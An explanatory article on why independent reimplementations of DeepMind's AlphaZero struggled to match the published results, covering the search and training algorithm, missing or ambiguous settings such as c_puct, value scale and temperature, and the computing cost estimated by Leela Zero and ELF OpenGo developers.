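# Reproducing AlphaZero: why independent reimplementations struggled to match the published results

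## What did DeepMind publish, and what would count as reproducing it?

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced it in December 2017. The program learns through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It starts with the rules and random moves, plays millions of games against itself, and adjusts its play according to the results. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented two months earlier, learned in much the same way but played only Go.

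DeepMind published papers about both systems and later added pseudocode, a program outline that does not run as it stands. It did not publish the actual program or the trained networks, so researchers and hobbyists who wanted their own AlphaZero had to write it from the description. Several of these reimplementations reached superhuman strength, but only after a great deal of time, money and fixing, which is somewhat surprising given how short the algorithm is.

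### The network and the search

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a board position as input and has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each move. The value, v, is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a policy over 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1.

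The policy alone gives decent moves, but they are far below champion level. AlphaZero improves on it with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, called the root. Each simulation adds one position to the tree. Some sources call simulations rollouts or playouts, but in older Go programs those words meant playing a game to the end with quick moves, which AlphaZero does not do. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move in its training games, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero.

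For every move in the tree the program stores three numbers: P, the probability from the policy; N, the count of simulations that have gone through the move; and Q, the average value those simulations brought back. A simulation begins with selection. From the root, the program takes the move with the highest score

Q + c_puct · P · sqrt(N_parent) / (1 + N)

and repeats this from the next position until it arrives at one that the network has not yet evaluated. N_parent is the number of visits to the position where the choice takes place, and c_puct is a constant that sets how strongly the search explores. This is the PUCT rule, here in the notation of Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess. The Q term favours moves that have done well so far. The other term is a bonus for exploration. It is large for moves that the policy rates highly,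 it shrinks each time the search tries the move, and it creeps back up while the search is busy elsewhere.

Next, the search evaluates the new position by running the network on it once. The network's policy output gives P for each legal move, with N and Q starting at zero, and its value output v is the evaluation of the position. If the game is already over, the search uses the actual result instead.

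In the last step, the update, the program goes back along the path to the root, adds one to N for each move on it, and recalculates each Q as the average including v. Because the players alternate and a position that is good for one is bad for the other, v has to change sign at every step.

Suppose a chess player has three legal moves, the search has run 100 simulations, and c_puct is 1.25. The square root of 100 is 10, and the scores are as follows.

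| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.12 | 1.25 × 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.106 | 0.226 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 1.25 × 0.30 × 10 / 26 = 0.144 | 0.244 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.05 | 1.25 × 0.10 × 10 / 6 = 0.208 | 0.158 |

Move A has the best average and the highest probability, but its 70 visits have removed most of its bonus, so the next simulation goes down B. Suppose that simulation ends in a poor position, worth −0.42 to the player choosing the move. B's count rises to 26 and its average drops to (25 × 0.10 − 0.42) / 26 = 0.08. B's score is now about 0.220 and A's is still about 0.226, so the following simulation goes down A.

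DeepMind's 2017 papers leave several settings unspecified, including the value of c_puct. The 2018 pseudocode, which survives in a copy posted by GitHub user erenon (2018) as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, replaces this constant with a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the visit count. The factor grows by only about 0.04 over the 800 simulations of a training move, but it would exceed 5 after a million simulations in a long match game.

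### From visit counts to training

When the simulations are finished, the program chooses its move by visit count and not by Q. A move with five visits can have a high average by luck; a move only collects hundreds of visits if it keeps scoring well. The probability of playing move a is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are simply shares of the visits. In the example, after 101 simulations, they are 69% for A, 26% for B and 5% for C. As τ approaches zero the program always plays the most visited move, A. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so that the games would differ, and close to zero afterwards. They also mixed random noise into the root's probabilities,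 with a weight of a quarter, so that the search might try any move at all.

The visit shares are also what the network learns from. In the example they are 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, where the network's own policy had 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Since the shares come from looking ahead, they usually point to stronger moves than the raw policy does. So the program stores them, and training pulls the policy towards them. For the value output the target is z, the final result of the game. Both targets enter one loss function, a measure of error that training tries to make small:

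l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, θ is the network's parameters, and c is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). If the value output was 0.10 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second term, the cross-entropy, is about 0.78 in the example. Its minimum there is 0.75, reached when the policy equals the visit shares. The third term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. Training computes how l changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers l.

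A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. Silver and colleagues treat this loop as a form of policy iteration, an old method in which a program alternates between evaluating its current way of playing and improving it. The loop is also a reason to expect trouble in a reimplementation, because if the search has a flaw, the network learns from flawed targets, and the next search relies on that network.

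### The self-play loop

A full training system runs these steps in parallel on many machines. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Go reimplementation at Facebook AI Research, divides AlphaGo Zero's version into four components. Self-play workers use the current network to play games. A replay buffer holds the 500,000 most recent games. At each training step, a training worker draws 2,048 random positions from the buffer and adjusts the network. Every 1,000 training steps, it sends a copy of the network to an evaluator.

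The evaluator plays 400 games between the new network and the current best one, and the new network replaces the current best in producing training games only if it wins more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues chose this margin to avoid selecting on noise alone. If the two networks are equally strong, the new network's share of wins has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so it would pass about one time in fifty.

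AlphaZero has no such test. It trains a single network continually, and the self-play workers always use the latest parameters. This makes the system simpler and puts improvements to use immediately, but if training makes the network worse, it still starts producing training games right away.

AlphaZero also differs from AlphaGo Zero in ways that follow from its wider range of games. AlphaGo Zero's value output estimated the chance of winning, because Go as DeepMind scored it has no draws, while AlphaZero's estimates the expected result. AlphaGo Zero used rotation and reflection to turn every position into eight. Go permits this but chess does not, and AlphaZero does not do it for any of its three games. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings by automated optimisation and reused them for AlphaZero. It changed little from game to game except the exploration noise and the learning rate,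 which is the size of each training adjustment.

### The results to match

Researchers usually state the strength of such programs in Elo, a rating scale from competitive chess. The difference d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point Elo gap means an expected score of about 76%, and the 55% threshold for AlphaGo Zero's networks corresponds to about 35 points. The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the Elo formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. That version gives 62% for a 200-point gap, while a figure caption in the same paper gives 75%. Someone working from the text alone has to catch errors like this, though anyone who knows Elo will easily correct this one.

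After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, and reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055, so the search added more than 2,000 points.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (December 2018), gives the final figures for AlphaZero. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The chess result corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points and the Go result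 to a little under 80. Draws are very common in chess at this level and compress Elo differences, so a 50-point lead there is more impressive than it looks.

These numbers differ somewhat from the ones that first made AlphaZero famous. In the 2017 preprint's 100-game chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, as the Chess Programming Wiki records. That result implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, but the games were played at one minute per move, and critics objected to the playing conditions. The journal match allowed each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. A Go training run took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the journal paper. In both papers, AlphaZero beat the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, not the one from the 40-day run. Silver and colleagues state in the preprint that they did not repeat the longer run. Anyone trying to reproduce AlphaZero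 therefore first has to specify which version they aim to match.

### What DeepMind released

The AlphaGo Zero paper, published in *Nature* in October 2017, describes the network layer by layer, the search, and the training schedule. The AlphaZero preprint followed in December. It explains much of its method by reference to the AlphaGo Zero paper and includes ten games against Stockfish. DeepMind gave reimplementers nothing more to work from for the next year.

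The journal paper appeared in *Science* on 7 December 2018, with the pseudocode in its supplement. DeepMind's announcement the day before, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), offered downloads of the paper, 210 chess games, 100 shogi games and some artwork, but no source code or trained network.

The pseudocode sets out the whole loop of self-play and training in Python-style code and gives numbers for many settings, including a replay buffer of one million games and training batches of 4,096 positions. But it has empty placeholders for the rules of the game, the board encoding, the network itself and the code that launches 5,000 self-play jobs. It also runs its simulations one after another. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes several search threads running in parallel, with a temporary penalty called virtual loss that discourages them from exploring the same moves, and the pseudocode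 includes neither.

In the 2018 thread *Alphazero news* on the computer chess forum TalkChess, the chess programmer Daniel Shawul argued that DeepMind should release the code and the networks for anyone to test. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, replied that in his personal view, the program depended so closely on DeepMind's and Google's internal systems that a release would take a lot of work and have little scientific value. He wrote that the ideas and algorithms were what mattered, and that DeepMind had published those in enough detail "that they can be replicated easily".

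Two months later, in a paper announcing that they had rebuilt it, Tian and colleagues called the approach "very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce" because of the amount of computation required and the missing code and models. This may contradict Lai less than it seems to, since Lai was talking about the algorithm, which a competent programmer can write in a few weeks for a small game, and Tian and colleagues meant superhuman Go, with thousands of processors.

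Some general evidence suggests that missing code makes papers harder to reproduce. In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) scored AI papers by how much work it would take to reproduce them from their documentation, then compared the scores with the outcomes of 22 earlier attempts, each limited to 40 working hours. Attempts succeeded less often when the implementation was poorly documented (a correlation of −0.37). The effect is moderate, the sample is small, and none of the evidence concerns AlphaZero, but it gives some reason to doubt Lai's optimism.

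A version of AlphaZero later appeared in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms that came out of DeepMind. The documentation, OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, states that this version is a reimplementation for illustration, not the code behind the paper's results. It can handle games like Connect Four, but its developers did not design it to reach superhuman strength in Go or chess. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a look back on ten years of this work, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), described the free public database of protein structures from AlphaFold, a later DeepMind system, but mentioned no release of AlphaZero's code or networks.

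### Four standards of reproduction

Whether anyone has reproduced AlphaZero depends on what has to match, and researchers define the terms differently. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* sets out the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, under which a result is reproducible if a new team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the new team can obtain it with materials it built itself. By that definition, no outsider can reproduce AlphaZero. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* describes another scheme, which separates repeating the procedure exactly, obtaining the same results, and reaching the same conclusions. For AlphaZero, it helps to distinguish four standards.

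In the strictest sense, reproducing AlphaZero means running DeepMind's program again, or training on DeepMind's self-play games, and getting the same outcome. Only DeepMind can do this. Silver and colleagues report in the journal paper that all their independent training runs reached similar performance. This is good evidence that the result was not a lucky run, but it cannot show whether the written description is complete, because the same people used the same program each time.

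Most reimplementations aim for the same method as AlphaZero, but it is hard to decide how much can change before it counts as a different method. Tian and colleagues kept closely to AlphaZero's training procedure, but they used graphics processors instead of Google's own chips and took the number of simulations and the replay buffer size from AlphaGo Zero. Few people would call that a different method. The chess project Lc0 also began from AlphaZero's design, but it has since replaced the type of network, split the value output into separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and changed how the search treats untried moves, so its strength today is weak evidence about the algorithm DeepMind published.

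Reproduction could instead mean matching AlphaZero's playing strength by any method. This is hard to test because nobody outside DeepMind can play against AlphaZero. Comparisons therefore rely on other opponents, such as the 2016 version of Stockfish, on hardware that only roughly matches DeepMind's. Results also depend heavily on thinking time. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 Elo for their final Go network, which is more than AlphaZero's published margin over either Stockfish or AlphaGo Zero. They describe their program as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, and a firmer claim would be hard to support given these limits on comparison.

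The last standard is supporting the same scientific claim. DeepMind claimed that a program can reach superhuman play from the rules alone, without human games or advice, and that one general algorithm does this for several games. A reimplementation can be much weaker than AlphaZero and still support the first part if it beats the best humans. The second part needs more than one game, so even a strong reimplementation that plays only Go doesn't test it.

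A program can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another. In 2018 an early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 Go professionals. This is strong evidence that self-play suffices in Go. But Tian and colleagues changed the code while that network was training, and they say that even they cannot reproduce it.

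## Which details were missing or ambiguous?

Tian and colleagues used a table to compare the settings for the network they trained after that prototype with DeepMind's, putting a question mark wherever they could find no value for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. The missing values include the size of AlphaZero's replay buffer, the virtual loss constant, and c_puct. DeepMind's papers also contain sentences that a careful reader can interpret in two ways. These probably caused more problems than the missing values, which were easy to see, because a programmer who picks the wrong interpretation doesn't know there is anything to check.

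### Numbers DeepMind left out

If c_puct is too low, the search settles on a move before it has properly explored the alternatives. If it is too high, the simulations are spread too widely to search far ahead. DeepMind found its value by automated optimisation, so reimplementers couldn't derive it from the description and had to find one themselves.

Tian and colleagues chose a c_puct of 1.5 in preliminary experiments, then compared it with 0.5 and 5.0. They trained a network with each value for up to 500,000 steps, a third of their full run, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 290,000 steps, and tested the networks against their prototype. The network with 1.5 was clearly the strongest, although it won only around 15% of its games at best. A large error in c_puct therefore weakens play considerably. But the alternatives were about three times smaller and three times larger, so a value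 in between could still be better than 1.5. They also plot only one run per value, and a network's strength varied a good deal within a single run, so luck may account for part of the difference.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a volunteer project, used whole training runs to search for a good c_puct value. According to *Leela in December*, its progress report for December 2018, the developers came to think that the value in an early run, Test10, was too low. They raised it to 5.0 for Test20, but that run "had never really worked", and they suspended it in November. Test30 kept 5.0 and added a technique called policy sharpening to counteract the side effects.

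The virtual loss constant sets the size of the temporary penalty that keeps parallel simulations from following the same path. Tian and colleagues chose 1 because it has a natural meaning, which is that each thread acts as if its unfinished simulation had ended in a loss. They found no reason to change it after a later test of other values. DeepMind's pseudocode runs simulations one at a time, so it doesn't show what value to use.

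In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues don't give the size of the replay buffer, but they write that parameters are identical to AlphaGo Zero's unless they specify otherwise. Tian and colleagues therefore used AlphaGo Zero's 500,000 games for ELF OpenGo. The AlphaZero pseudocode uses one million. Tian and colleagues still describe the size as unspecified in their paper, which appeared two months after the pseudocode became public. DeepMind may have used the smaller buffer for the preprint and the larger one for the journal paper, which reports different training runs, but outsiders can't tell.

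The ELF OpenGo paper has a similar gap. Tian and colleagues say their buffer holds 500,000 games, but also that it consists of 50 queues of at most 4,000 games each, which makes at most 200,000. Anyone rebuilding ELF OpenGo can't tell from the paper alone which figure is right, but they can check the code, because Facebook, unlike DeepMind, published it.

The pseudocode also filled some less-noticed gaps. Silver and colleagues write in the preprint that the learning rate started at 0.2 for every game and that they lowered it three times, but they don't say when. The pseudocode lists the drops at 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps, out of 700,000. A comment beside them gives the starting rate for Go as 0.02, which contradicts the preprint's 0.2. A Go programmer working from the preprint alone could not have known this.

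### The exchange of 7 December 2018

The pseudocode cleared up some questions but raised others. On the day the journal paper came out, Matthew Lai of DeepMind posted the pseudocode's list of settings in the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news*. A user called crem replied with a list of inconsistencies. The Chess Programming Wiki identifies crem as Alexander Lyashuk, who wrote release announcements for the Leela Chess Zero blog.

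Lyashuk noticed that the paper and the pseudocode differ on how AlphaZero picks its moves in training games. In the paper, it picks them at random in proportion to their visit counts, with no mention of this ever stopping. In the pseudocode, it does this for the first 30 moves and then plays the most visited move. In some of the match games against Stockfish, AlphaZero chose at random among moves whose value was within 1% of the best one, to make the games more varied. Lyashuk also asked what the 1% was a percentage of.

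Lai answered that the random choice lasts up to move 30 in training, with a temperature of 1. He said the 1% meant an absolute difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if the top move is worth 0.8, any move worth at least 0.79 qualifies.

Lyashuk had not expected the search to use values from 0 to 1, because the paper's values run from −1 to 1. He saw that the range affected two other details. The pseudocode gives a move with no visits a value of 0, which is a loss on a scale from 0 to 1, not a draw. The right size of c_puct also depends on the range of the values. Lai confirmed in *Alphazero news* that the search uses values from 0 to 1 throughout and that untried moves start as losses. The program shifts the network's evaluations onto that scale before using them. It uses −1 to 1 only for the training targets, so that they centre on zero.

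Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela Zero and worked on its chess offshoot, found this "a bit funny". His team had first used the 0 to 1 scale because older papers on tree search did. They switched to −1 to 1 after people pointed out that the AlphaZero papers used it. Their first version had been right, and they introduced the difference by following the papers more closely. It was noticed only because someone asked what 1% meant.

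### What the value scale changes

Let q be a value on the 0 to 1 scale and v the same value on the −1 to 1 scale, so that v = 2q − 1. Write U for the part of the exploration bonus that c_puct multiplies, P · sqrt(N_parent) / (1 + N). A program that searches with v gives each move the score

v + c_puct · U = 2q − 1 + c_puct · U = 2 · (q + (c_puct / 2) · U) − 1

Doubling every score and subtracting 1 doesn't change which move scores highest. So among tried moves, a search on the −1 to 1 scale makes the same choices as a search on the 0 to 1 scale with half the c_puct. The same constant therefore explores twice as strongly on DeepMind's 0 to 1 scale, and a programmer using the −1 to 1 scale needs 2.5 to reproduce DeepMind's 1.25.

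The chess example with moves A, B and C used the −1 to 1 scale. After 101 simulations, with c_puct at 1.25, the two scales give the following scores.

| Move | Bonus | Q from −1 to 1 | Score | Q from 0 to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.226 | 0.56 | 0.666 |
| B | 0.140 | 0.08 | 0.220 | 0.54 | 0.680 |
| C | 0.209 | −0.05 | 0.159 | 0.475 | 0.684 |

Changing the value scale reverses the order of the moves. On the −1 to 1 scale, the next simulation goes to A, which already has 70 visits, while on DeepMind's scale it goes to C, which has five.

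The error has the opposite effect on moves that the search has not tried yet. Suppose the search has put all its visits into one move with a probability of 0.60 and an average value slightly better than a draw (0.55 on the 0 to 1 scale, 0.10 on the −1 to 1 scale). Another legal move has a probability of 0.02 and no visits. If untried moves start as losses on the 0 to 1 scale, the second move gets its first visit after about 540 simulations. If they start as draws on the −1 to 1 scale, it gets one after about 60. AlphaZero's training searches have only 800 simulations, so in the first case the program hardly looks at unlikely moves. Someone who copies the formula, the 1.25 and the initial 0 but uses the wrong scale therefore gets a search that tries too many unlikely moves once and then explores too little among the moves it has tried. The two errors may partly offset each other, which would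 make them harder to notice.

Programmers call the starting value of an untried move first-play urgency. Setting it to a draw is awkward because the effect depends on who is winning. In a bad position, where every tried move averages −0.6, an untried move looks better than any of them, so the search works through all the legal moves. In a good position, it keeps to the moves it has already tried. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) avoided this with a rule from Leela Zero, which takes the average value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried. According to Lc0's guide, untried moves have lower probabilities, so they are likely to be worse. Pascutto asked Lai whether DeepMind had considered 0.5 or the parent position's value.

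Lc0's guide still incorrectly states that AlphaZero sets the value of an untried move to 0, "i.e. draw value". The project's December 2018 progress report correctly describes AlphaZero as assuming a loss. The mistake is natural because the guide describes values as running from −1 to 1, where 0 would be a draw. Many newcomers learn the algorithm from this guide and are likely to repeat the mistake.

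The project did adjust c_puct. Its progress report gives DeepMind's value as 2.4, presumably 1.25 converted to the −1 to 1 scale, although an exact conversion gives 2.5. The forum user Jupiter (2018), in *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1*, lists the program's defaults two weeks after the exchange: a starting value of 3.0, DeepMind's constant of 19,652 for how quickly c_puct grows with the visit count, and a multiplier of 2.0 on that growth. The multiplier matches what the change of scale requires, but the starting value is slightly higher than necessary.

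### Random moves and drawn endgames

The question about random moves had larger consequences, at least for Leela Chess Zero. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the temperature falls to nearly zero after 30 moves. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues write only that "Moves are selected in proportion to the root visit count" and that anything they haven't specified is the same as in AlphaGo Zero. The sentence about visit counts could describe only the first 30 moves, but Leela Chess Zero's developers took it to cover the whole game.

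Even the number 30 can be misread. The pseudocode counts each player's turn as a move, as Go players do. Chess players count a turn by White and a turn by Black as one move, so they would say the random phase ends after move 15.

Randomness in the training games keeps the openings varied but does harm in endgames. Pascutto explained that Leela tended to evaluate theoretically drawn endgames as winnable because this deliberate randomness eventually made one side blunder in its training games.

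Suppose that the weaker side in a drawn endgame has exactly one move each turn that holds the draw, and that the search gives this move 97% of its visits. A program that always plays the most visited move holds the draw, but one that picks moves in proportion to their visits has only about a 30% chance (0.97^40) of playing the right move 40 times in a row. If every mistake loses, the stronger side wins about 70% of the games. The network learns from these results, so its value for the stronger side approaches +0.7 when it should be 0.

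This error doesn't show up in training because the network predicts the results of its training games quite accurately. The predictions fail only in matches, where neither side plays random moves. The program may then give up a real advantage to reach an endgame that it wrongly evaluates as winning.

The progress report also calls temperature "the main culprit" for Leela's weak endgames. The developers had seen the risk and had looked for one constant temperature that would vary the openings without spoiling too many endings. Neither Pascutto nor the report describes an experiment that changed only the temperature, so this is a diagnosis by people who knew the program well, not a measured effect. But the mechanism is simple and predicts the specific weakness they saw.

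One part of the temperature question stayed unclear even after Lai's answers. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the probability of a move is proportional to N^(1/τ). The journal paper describes the extra variety in the Stockfish games as softmax sampling with a temperature of 10, and Lai confirmed that this means a probability proportional to exp(N/10). For two moves with 70 and 26 visits, the first formula with τ = 10 makes the choice almost even, at 1.1 to 1, while the second favours the more visited move by about 80 to 1. In a match game AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions per second, so visit counts differ by thousands and the exponential formula would nearly always choose the most visited move, which is strange for a rule meant to add variety. Lai also called the sampling in the training games softmax, with a temperature of 1, but there the exponential formula would remove practically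 all randomness. DeepMind presumably chose training moves in proportion to their visit counts, as the paper says.

### One symbol for two probabilities

When the temperature drops to zero after move 30, the program always plays the most visited move. It is unclear whether the network should still learn the visit shares from those positions, or learn a probability of 1 for the most visited move and 0 for all others.

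The papers don't settle whether the training targets are greedy when the moves are, because they use the symbol π for both. In the preprint by Silver and colleagues, the search outputs π "either proportionally or greedily with respect to the visit counts". The program picks its moves from π, and training brings the network's policy closer to π. Taken literally, this makes the targets greedy whenever the moves are. Tian and colleagues noticed the ambiguity and trained on the plain visit shares for every move.

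The developer of AlphaZero.jl, a reimplementation in Julia, later ran into the same problem and resolved it in a conversation with people from Lc0. According to the summary in the forum thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, the temperature belongs in the rule for choosing moves, but the training target should be N(a)/N, the share of visits, regardless of the temperature. The developer called the AlphaGo Zero paper misleading on this point and expected the correction to significantly improve the program's Connect Four play. The post gives no measurements from before and after the correction.

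The two readings give the same probabilities at a temperature of 1, which are 69%, 26% and 5% in the chess example. At 0.5, the program squares the visit counts before turning them into probabilities, which gives 87%, 12% and less than 1%. A network trained on these figures learns to give C almost no probability. Because the exploration bonus is proportional to that probability, the next search hardly visits C, and its next training target is even lower. If C is the best move but the search needed more time to establish that, the program may never find it.

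The word "temperature" is also ambiguous. Lc0 uses it for both the move-selection temperature and the policy temperature, which flattens or sharpens the network's probabilities before the search uses them. The policy temperature doesn't appear in the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to the AlphaZero.jl summary, the policy temperature should typically be above 1 and the move-selection temperature below 1, so someone who confuses them will adjust both in the wrong direction.

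### Trying the revealed settings

Leela Chess Zero's developers experimented with DeepMind's settings from the time they got them until about 17 December. They concluded that policy sharpening is bad, that AlphaZero's parameters are good, and that changing parameters in the middle of a run makes the results hard to interpret.

The third lesson weakens the other two. The developers were changing Test30, a run already well under way, so a network's strength after a change still depended on everything it had learned under the old settings. They also had several new settings to try within eleven days. They stopped because the project's best network was an old one, its strength had not improved for almost six months, and volunteers were gradually leaving. On 19 December the developers lowered the learning rate, which usually brings a quick gain and did so here. Test30 soon produced the network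 that the project sent to the top division of a major computer chess championship. It is impossible to say how much of that network's strength came from DeepMind's settings and how much from the lower learning rate.

### How much do the settings matter?

A cleaner test would train many networks from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Nobody can afford that for full-size Go or chess, but a few researchers have done it for small games.

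*Searching by learning* (Wang, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, examined 12 settings of a simple open-source reimplementation that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. Each run changed one setting to its minimum or maximum value and left the rest at their defaults. This design takes 25 runs, each of which took two to three days on one graphics card. Training loss was lowest with a c_puct of 0.5 instead of the default 1.0, and with random move choice ending after 10 moves instead of 15. Wang was surprised that keeping only the games from the latest round of self-play gave a lower loss than keeping those from the last 20 or 40 rounds.

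These results are hard to apply to playing strength, partly because Wang ran each setting only once. Also, training loss measures how well the network predicts its own games, and those games may be easier to predict when a program explores less or learns only from its most recent games. Leela, for example, made good predictions in endgames but played them badly.

Wang measured playing strength in a second experiment, which varied four settings: the number of rounds of self-play and training, the number of games in each round, the number of simulations per move, and the number of passes through the data. Trying three values of each produced 81 trained players. These and a player that moved at random played a tournament of more than 33,000 games, in which every pair met 10 times. More rounds helped most. More simulations and more passes generally helped too, but with the most rounds, games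 and simulations, 15 passes produced a weaker player than 10, probably because the network had started to memorise its examples. Wang concludes that a limited budget is best used for more rounds. This advice is useful for a small project, but DeepMind either specified each of the four settings in its papers or made it irrelevant by training continuously. The tournament didn't test c_puct, the temperature cutoff or the buffer.

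Another study looked at α, a setting that DeepMind did publish, which controls the shape of the random noise at the root. A smaller α concentrates the noise on a few moves instead of spreading it evenly over all of them. DeepMind used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. Assuming roughly 35, 80 and 250 legal moves, α times the number of moves is 10.5, 12 and 7.5, so a programmer with a new game might start with an α of 10 divided by the number of legal moves.

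Weiner, Montañez and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, tested ten values of α from 0.01 to 100 on Connect Four. For each value, they trained ten networks with different random starting parameters, then had the networks play one another, four games per pairing. Networks trained with the best values won about 45% of their games, compared with 32% for α = 100, which amounts to nearly uniform noise. The peak was close to 1, not far from the roughly 1.4 that the rule of thumb suggests for Connect Four's maximum of seven legal moves. Weiner and colleagues also simulated an abstract game tree, where the best α fell and the range of good values narrowed as the number of moves grew. If this carries over to real games, a poor choice would hurt performance more in Go than in Connect Four.

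They also trained ten networks for four times as long, five with α = 0.7 and five with α = 100. When the two groups played each other, the α = 0.7 networks won 45% of games, lost 12% and drew the rest, a lead of about 120 Elo points. That is a large gap for one parameter, especially one that affects only the root of the search. However, these programs ran 40 simulations per move, while AlphaZero runs 800, and Weiner and colleagues caution that their main comparison needs more tests to establish statistical significance.

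## How much computation does a reproduction take, and what made it cheaper?

Experiments on Connect Four take little computation because the games are short and the networks small. For full-size Go, the first outsiders to estimate the computation required doubted that they could train even one network. In *Zero performance*, a thread on a computer Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) estimated that repeating DeepMind's longest AlphaGo Zero run on his own graphics card would take about 1,700 years.

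### From 1,700 years to 15

Pascutto had rebuilt the 40-block network from the paper. A block is a small group of layers, and a network with more blocks generally plays better but takes longer to evaluate a position. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a top consumer card, his copy evaluated 16,000 positions in 93 seconds, so the 1,600 simulations behind one training move took 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had reported 0.4 seconds. He took the number of games from the paper and guessed that they lasted 200 moves on average:

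29,000,000 games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He was interested in organising volunteers, but he expected about 10 people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck, which still meant waiting 20 to 170 years. He hoped someone on the list would find a mistake of "a factor of 100 or more" in his figures.

Pascutto's arithmetic was right, but he didn't know how many machines DeepMind had used. He first estimated seven years because he assumed the 64 graphics processors (GPUs) mentioned in the paper were the whole system. Those GPUs only trained the network, and the paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the games.

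In his blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (Modern Descartes, 2017), Brian Lee calculated the missing processor count from AlphaGo Zero's shorter, three-day run. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, would take one processor 500 million seconds, or nearly 6,000 days. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run games on about 2,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, at once. Lee adds that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, confirmed the number.

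In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, slides about the Facebook project, Tian says one GPU would need 15.5 years to generate 4.9 million games, about a hundredth of Pascutto's estimate.

| | Longest run, one consumer card | Three-day run, one TPU | Three-day run, "1 GPU" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 29 million | 5 million | 4.9 million |
| Moves per game | 200 | 250 | not given |
| Seconds per move | 9.3 | 0.4 | not given |
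| Years | 1,700 | 16 | 15.5 |

Tian's slides allow about 100 seconds per game, which is 250 moves at DeepMind's speed of 0.4 seconds per move. So Tian probably used DeepMind's speed, which would make the "GPU" in his slide one of DeepMind's TPUs. The GPUs at Facebook played about one move per second with a network of that size, so one of them would have needed almost 40 years to play the same games.

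The estimates describe two different runs on very different machines, which explains the rest of the gap. Pascutto's estimate covered six times as many games and allowed 23 times as long for each move. The network accounts for a factor of about two in the time per move, because he had timed one with 40 blocks, while DeepMind's 0.4 seconds applied to one with 20. The remaining factor of about 12 reflects DeepMind's faster hardware and software.

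On the mailing list, Álvaro Begué proposed using 20 blocks instead of 40 and half as many channels, the separate features that each layer computes for every point on the board. Halving the blocks halves the computation and halving the channels quarters it, so together these changes would reduce it by a factor of eight. Pascutto added that 400 simulations per move might be enough, which would reduce it by another factor of four. He now thought that ten people could get some results in a few months.

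But a 32-fold reduction still leaves 53 years of computation on one card, or more than five years for ten people with one card each. He must also have expected a smaller network to need far fewer games, and he wondered how much Elo the program would lose as a result. Starting small would at least waste no work, because the saved games could later train a bigger network. Leela Zero, his volunteer project, later enlarged its network in stages.

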